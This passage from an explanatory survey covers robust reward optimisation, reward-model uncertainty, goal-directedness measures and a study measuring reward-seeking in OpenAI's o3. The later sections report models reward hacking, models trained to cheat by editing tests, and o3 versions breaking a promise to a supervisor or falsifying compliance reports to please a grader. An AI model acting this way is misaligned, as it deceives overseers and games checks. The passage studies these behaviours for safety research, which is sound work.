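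For a policy with *m* = 1 and χ² = 2, the second square root is 1. If the correlation *r* is 0.8, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the policy is sure to beat the reference. If *r* is 0.5, the bound is 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, and the policy may be a case of reward hacking. The bound changes sign at *r* ≈ 0.71.

With *r* = 0.8, the worst-case reward for this policy is 1.4*p* − 0.6(*L* − 1). If a pair's proxy reward is one standard deviation above average and the policy visits it four times as often as the reference does, its worst-case reward is 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4. The adversary lowers the reward most for pairs that the policy visits far more often than their proxy rewards would explain.

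The formula can also be written with angles, as √χ² × cos(α + θ), where cos α = *m*/√χ² and cos θ = *r*. The improvement is certain only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping training early has the same condition, but the angles here are measured with more weight on pairs that the reference policy visits often. In the example, α is 45 degrees, and θ is 37 degrees for *r* = 0.8 and 60 degrees for *r* = 0.5.

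The same geometry shows how much the new objective gains over the older penalty. With the older penalty, training maximises the proxy return minus √(1 − r²)√χ², which guarantees an improvement of that difference divided by *r*. For the example policy, this guarantee is 0.19 and −0.45, compared with 0.2 and −0.37 under the new objective. The new max-min bound is exact for its set of rewards, but only slightly tighter in this example.

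### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a language model and on the four simulated tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward was one with 8 billion. The true rewards below are in each task's own units. The worst cases are in standard deviations, at the value of *r* used in training.

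| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

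The max-min policy beat the reference policy in all five environments, while the policy with the χ² penalty fell below the reference in the pandemic task. The χ² policy earned more true reward than the max-min policy in three of the five environments, but it had an advantage because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not have.

A policy that copies the reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, so the best possible value of the max-min objective is at least 0. But every worst case in the last column is negative, so by the method's own measure the trained policies are worse than the reference policy. The bound therefore does not guarantee any of the five improvements, and the evidence for them is the measured true reward.

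Both methods need the ratio *f*/*f*₀, which they estimate with a network trained to distinguish the two policies' visits. Liu and colleagues trained this network for much longer than Laidlaw and colleagues had. When they also trained it longer for the χ² penalty, the true reward rose to −11.06 in the pandemic task and −48,300 in the insulin task, almost as high as with max-min. Much of the gain in those tasks therefore comes from a better estimate of the ratio rather than the new objective.

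The method is also sensitive to *r*. In every environment except the language model, Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of *r* from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 13 of the 36 policies earned more true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic task, even *r* = 0.1, which in theory should keep the policy close to the reference, gave −1,428, far below the reference policy's −1,004. They selected *r* by worst-case return, which does not require the true reward, and the table shows the selected policies.

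### Where the reference policy never goes

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the correlation puts no limit on the true reward there, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. χ² is infinite for any policy that visits that pair. The method can therefore only change how often the agent does things that the reference policy already does. If the parcel robot's older routine never takes the garden path, max-min training cannot teach the robot to take it, even if the path is short and has no vases.

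In practice, the network that estimates the ratio can miss such visits. In the traffic task, the policy with the χ² penalty spent 0.038% of its time in pairs that the reference policy never visited, and the max-min policy spent none. In the tomato task, the shares were 0.025% and 0.001%, respectively.

The worst cases in the table exclude these visits, and including them can change how two methods compare. When the network was trained for longer, the penalty method had a worst case of −1.09 in the tomato task, better than max-min's −1.37, but it spent three times as long in unvisited pairs. Max-min is safer only if one of those pairs can lower the reward by more than about 13,500 standard deviations. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no visits to new pairs by any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

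### Pessimism about reward models

The reward model in language-model training is a proxy too. In 2023, Gao and colleagues trained language models on one reward model and scored them with a stronger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. As the language model moved further from its initial version, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) start from this over-optimisation problem in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

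Some of the error in a reward model is random. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one short factual answer about who created Superman. This variation can't be seen in a single model's score, but disagreement within a group of models, called an ensemble, can show which scores are doubtful.

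One can then lower the doubtful scores before training on them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores. An adversary may shift this distribution towards lower scores but pays β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The score that results is

−β log E[exp(−score/β)]

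A large β heavily penalizes shifting, so the result is close to the average score. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Researchers had already used all three rules as rough remedies: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, with the multiple chosen by trial.

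If eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −2, the mean score is 0.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.32 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −3.20 |

In the last row, the normal approximation gives a score below all ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

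Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with both signs reversed, β log E[exp(score/β)], by treating training as Bayesian inference. This formula raises uncertain scores, so pessimism does not follow from the mathematics alone. The argument for lowering uncertain scores is that optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice between three responses. The worst response has the noisiest score, so it often looks best. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that ignored the noise did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that moved less towards responses with noisy scores.

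### Minimising the worst regret

A pessimistic score lowers the value of a response even if every alternative is equally doubtful. Wang and colleagues apply the minimax-regret rule to language models instead, comparing the policy with the best policy under the same plausible reward. Their set contains every distribution of rewards within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned scores, meaning that one would have to move the scores only so far, on average, to produce it. Expected return depends only on the average reward for each response, which simplifies the set. For a given prompt it becomes every list of rewards *s* with

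Σ |sᵢ − r̂ᵢ| ≤ δ

where r̂ᵢ is the learned score of response *i* and δ is the total error allowed. The objective is

min over π of max over s of [ max over i of sᵢ − Σ πᵢ sᵢ ]

Minimax regret is hard to compute in general planning problems, but here a complete response counts as a single action, and a sufficiently flexible model can treat every prompt as a separate problem. The worst reward then has a simple form, in which the adversary raises one response by δ and leaves the others alone. The regret is

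r̂ᵢ + δ − δπᵢ − Σ πⱼ r̂ⱼ

so the adversary picks the response with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which combines a high score with a low probability under the policy. To protect itself, the policy gives some probability to each strong rival:

πᵢ = max(r̂ᵢ − t, 0) / δ

for every response except the one with the highest score, which gets the rest. The threshold *t* falls as δ grows, so more responses receive some probability.

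Suppose three responses have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table compares the policy with the lowest worst-case regret and the policy with the highest worst-case value, using the same set of rewards.

| Error allowed, δ | Probabilities, worst-case regret | Probabilities, worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 53%, 43%, 3% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

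With δ = 1, always giving the top response has a worst-case regret of 0.8, because the true reward of the second response could be 1.8. The 60–40 mixture reduces this to 0.48.

### Why regret leads to less hedging

Under worst-case value, the adversary lowers the reward of the response that the policy uses most, so the best defence is to spread probability equally over several responses. The scores determine how many responses the policy uses, but not how it splits probability between them. Under worst-case regret, the adversary has to make some response a better alternative to the policy, and a low-scoring response is a weak alternative even after its reward rises by δ. The policy can therefore keep most of its probability on high-scoring responses.

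Wang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards rank the responses in the same order as the scores, the regret policy earns at least as much as the value policy. The advantage can disappear if the ranking is wrong. With δ = 2, the true rewards could be 0, 0.8 and 1. The regret policy then earns 0.38, while the equal mixture earns 0.6.

Another reason is that regret ignores uncertainty that affects all the competing policies equally. Suppose every good policy gives a certain response half the time, but only 1% of the reward model's training data concerns that response. Worst-case value penalizes each policy for relying on the response's uncertain score. Regret compares policies, so any error in that score cancels between two that give the response equally often. Similarly, the bound that Wang and colleagues derive for worst-case value depends on how much the best policy uses poorly covered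 responses, while their bound for regret depends on how differently the best policy and its plausible rivals use them. The regret bound is not always smaller, because two rivals can rely on different poorly covered responses.

### Experiments with robust regret

There are far too many possible responses to solve the problem exactly. Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus to the scores in GRPO, a standard algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. In principle, the whole bonus should go to the response whose score the adversary would raise. A "soft" version divides the bonus among the generated responses, because that response may not be one of them. The allowed error can also grow as the model being trained moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to be less accurate farther away.

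They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on a proxy that agreed with a larger gold model on about 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold score and its proxy score at that point. The gold scores are improvements over the starting model, averaged over five runs. PPO is another standard training algorithm.

| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point |
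|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft bonus, growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Training on worst-case value gave the worst results, even though it used the same information about the allowed error, so excessive caution did more harm here than over-optimisation. The advantage of regret depended on the refinements, since the version that gave the whole bonus to one response did worse than ordinary GRPO.

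These are the best points along each training run, and knowing when to stop requires the gold model. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the other settings. The training losses contained no KL penalty, so the comparison does not show whether the method beats the most common remedy for over-optimisation.

### An error that more data does not remove

A better reward model would allow a smaller set of plausible rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a limit on how far data can help. The learner receives *N* rewards for responses to various prompts, together with a finite class of candidate reward functions, |F| in number. The true reward need not be one of them, and the closest candidate has a mean squared error of ε on the data. A number *C* measures coverage and is large if the data rarely include the responses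 that a good policy would need. Whatever the learner does, some true reward consistent with these conditions gives it an expected regret of at least

(1/48) × [ √(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N) ]

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term vanishes as *N* grows, but the first does not contain *N*.

The proof uses prompts with two possible responses, one of which appears in the data only one time in *C*. For half the prompts, every candidate scores the two responses equally, but the rare one is actually somewhat better or worse. An error that affects only rare responses adds little to the average error. With *C* = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best candidate can be wrong by 0.14 about the rare response to each of these prompts and still have a mean squared error of 0.001. There are too many such prompts to learn from the data which response is better for each.

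The guaranteed loss in this example is small, about 0.002 from the first term, though Lee and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant. The number of prompts in the construction also grows with *N*. Unlimited data on a fixed list of prompts would settle every case, but this is less reassuring for a language model that keeps receiving new prompts.

Some errors do disappear if the reward model learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. In another of their examples, response 1 is better than response 2 by 1/8 for each of two prompts, but every response to prompt 1 earns an extra 3/4. The data mostly pair response 1 with prompt 2 and response 2 with prompt 1, so the average reward is 0.31 for response 1 and 0.56 for response 2. A model that cannot represent the extra reward prefers response 2 for both prompts and has a regret of 1/8. Fitting the differences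 cancels the extra reward, and the model correctly prefers response 1.

In a test with real language-model responses, Lee and colleagues used three existing reward models in turn as the true reward. Fitting reward differences gave lower regret than fitting the rewards themselves once there were at least 64 scored responses per prompt. With 512 responses per prompt, regret was 9.7% to 24.0% lower.

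### When the true reward is outside the set

All the guarantees for these training methods assume that the true reward belongs to the set. Liu and colleagues tested a variant of the max-min method that restricts the set to weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights, which makes the adversary weaker and the worst reward easier to interpret. With the proxy's own features, the trained policies had worst-case improvements of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, meaning that they beat the reference under every reward in the set. But the true rewards lie outside this set because they involve journey times and political costs, which the proxies leave out. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst cases with the true reward's features, the improvements fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

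Ensembles instead depend on the assumption that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement among the networks and among the human annotators. Singha (2026) states this as an inequality in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulated tasks with synthetic annotators. But if every reward model has learned from the same data to prefer long answers, they will all give a long bad answer a similarly high score, and the method will accept it. The drop from 39% to 0.15% in the three-response example also depends on the errors being independent, averaging zero and having a known variance.

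To check part of the assumption for correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's visits and calculating a confidence interval for *r*. If 100 labelled visits gave a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the policy with *m* = 1 and χ² = 2 would still have a guaranteed improvement of 0.02.

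Such a sample will probably miss rare disasters. Suppose the true reward equals the rescaled proxy except in one state, which the reference policy visits once in a million steps and where the true reward is 1,000 points lower. That state accounts for half the variance of the true reward, so the real correlation between the two rewards is about 0.71. A sample of 100 visits will almost certainly miss that state and give a correlation of 1. With *r* = 1 the max-min objective has no penalty, so nothing discourages the agent from visiting that state.

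Enlarging the set makes it more likely to include the true reward, but it also weakens the guarantee. As *r* approaches zero, the max-min method can guarantee almost no improvement over the reference policy. The robust-regret method does not use a reference policy in this way. As δ grows, its exact solution approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish.

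## Whether a trained model tells one reward from another (2022 onward)

An analyst can calculate the parcel robot's return under reward B from its visitation frequencies, and can also calculate its regret with a model of the house. Both calculations are possible even if nothing inside the robot corresponds to B. Armstrong and O'Rourke's agents use rewards they might have had, but only because their designers built that step in. Researchers have to test an ordinary trained system to find out whether it distinguishes one reward from another.

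### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a designed plug does, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. Left becomes the better choice if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, or makes the ice reverse the mouse's move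 with probability 0.75. The mouse passes the test if it switches after enough rounds to learn about the change. Changing a single round doesn't test the mouse, because it has no chance to find out about the change.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish an agent's goals from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. A variable counts as a goal if the agent still responds to changes in how the variable comes about, even after the experimenter has removed all its further effects.

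Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under some assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another is that no two agents have the same goal. If a robot and a human share a utility function, for example, the procedure labels them as one agent.

The answer also depends on whether the system includes the process that designed or trained it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a new environment but the frozen policy generally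 does not. A frozen Fast robot keeps breaking vases after its owner switches to reward B, even if training on B would have produced Careful.

### How well a reward predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' test requires someone to label in advance which parts of a model are rules the experimenter can change. The same mouse counts as an agent only when the diagram includes these labels. They propose a measure that needs no labels and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

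For a given reward, they first ask what a system pursuing it would do at each level of skill. For every achievable return, they take the most random policy that earns it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. In a Markov decision process these policies form a family π_β, where β is the rationality parameter from Boltzmann models of choice. Here β can also be zero, which means random choices, or negative, which means choices that tend to avoid the reward. The score of a policy π is

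max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions and *n* is the number of actions available at each. The score measures how much better the reward predicts the policy's actions than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

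Doubling the reward or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged, because the best β adjusts to the new scale. Reversing the sign of the reward also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese still scores 0.69. The score can therefore differ sharply from regret. The parcel robot is an example, if we treat its choice between Fast, Careful and Idle as a single decision.

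| Policy | Reward | Regret | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Fast | A | 0 | 1.10 |
| Always Fast | B | 6 | 1.10 |
| Always Careful | A | 3 | 0.05 |
| Always Careful | B | 0 | 1.10 |

Fast is the best policy under A and the worst under B, and either fact is enough to predict it perfectly. Careful earns 70% of the best return under A, but A hardly helps to predict it, because a robot pursuing A with any skill would choose Fast more often. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random, which would separate the first two rows.

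If the reward is unknown, one can search for the reward that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score from the search stayed around 34. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did.

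The measure also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. In a house without vases, A and B predict the robot's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate changes to the environment, like those in Kenton and colleagues' test, might separate a true goal from one that merely fits the observed behaviour. The measure also reveals little about a language model if only its text is observed, because with enough freedom in choosing the reward, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions.

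### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

A language model can learn about a reward by reading about it, so researchers can change what it believes is rewarded without changing its task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

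Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that reward hacks by spinning in circles to collect points, but has no concept of a reward. A coding model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it could cheat on its tests and refrains only because a grader might notice.

The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. The documents covered what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the models could not copy an example. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that this is unreliable because models can distrust statements in a prompt.

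Changing only the belief about the grader leaves another ambiguity. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature *f* and another party prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

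gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the other party prefers *f*)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Suppose the parcel robot could read, and one copy read that the grader rewards only deliveries while the owner wants intact vases. Another copy read that the grader rewards intact vases while the owner wants only deliveries. A robot that follows the grader would choose Fast in the first case and Careful in the second. One that follows its owner would do the reverse, and one that ignores both would behave the same way in both cases.

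The study is an experiment on reward counterfactuals because the two copies are meant to differ only in which behaviour they believe earns reward. Both face the same task, and neither is rewarded for what it does in the test. By contrast, rescoring changes the reward but not the behaviour, and retraining lets the agent learn from the new reward itself.

### Later versions sided more with the grader

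Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They began with three coding style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Testing every pair of parties in both directions for each choice required 36 trained copies of each version. The documents for opposing parties matched in number and total length.

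Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late versions, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed less, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase in the grader's gap was clear in short Python exercises but smaller and less certain in some longer tasks.

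They then tested a more important choice, in which the model needed a tool to finish a coding task but could unlock it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

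| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted completion, so that belief did not make it more dishonest. Nearly all of its gap arose because the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty became honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a compliance report, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

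To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps always favoured the party each copy was trained to please. But in the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

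They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than those methods.

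### Doubts about the measurement

The gap depends partly on what a model recalls. In one published example, the late version of o3 recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. It was following the only preference it recalled, not choosing the grader over its developer. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the rise, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained it. They also acknowledge that training on the documents might change more than a model's beliefs.

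All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the rise with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. They had to revise their own documents and training settings extensively to get reliable results.

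### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A coding trick may work in only one training environment, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which could help test such arguments.

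A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model uses each strategy in proportion to its weight, and each round of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment by 1.1. A narrow trick, which works in only one environment, starts with a weight of 1/100. Thinking about the grader, which works in every environment, starts at 1/10,000. After 100 rounds in one environment, both weights have grown about 13,800-fold, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with a different trick, each trick's weight grows only 2.6-fold. The weight of thinking about the grader still grows 13,800-fold, which makes it about 53 times as common as each trick.

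Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in training could still make reward-seeking dominant when it started out rarer. But rare and common strategies grow at the same rate in the calculation above. In Shang and colleagues' model of policy gradient training, common outputs gain much faster than rare ones, so a strategy that starts out rare might never catch up.

Variety in training environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good behaviour, because doing what the user intended also works across environments as long as the grader rewards it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that fit training about equally well, and that some training techniques could make good motivations fit nearly as well. The o3 results don't test the hypothesis about variety, because they compare earlier and later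 stages of one run rather than narrow and varied training of equal length.

### Following a reward without calculating regret

The late version's behaviour in the promise test is evidence that it was sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. It sometimes mentioned graders in its written reasoning, but a model can also act on such beliefs without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from the internals of other models. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

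A model can represent its grader without calculating regret. It can use single quotation marks because graders like them just by remembering that preference and following it, without working out what the best possible policy would earn. In these tests, each copy had two options and a belief that clearly favoured one of them, so a model would have chosen the same option whether it followed a simple rule, maximised expected reward or minimised regret.

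Some of these possibilities could lead to different choices if the agent were less certain about the reward. If the parcel robot knew only the range of the vase penalty, for example, its choices would show whether it followed maximin or minimax regret. But if it assigned probabilities to the possible penalties, its choices would be the same whether it minimised expected regret or maximised expected return.
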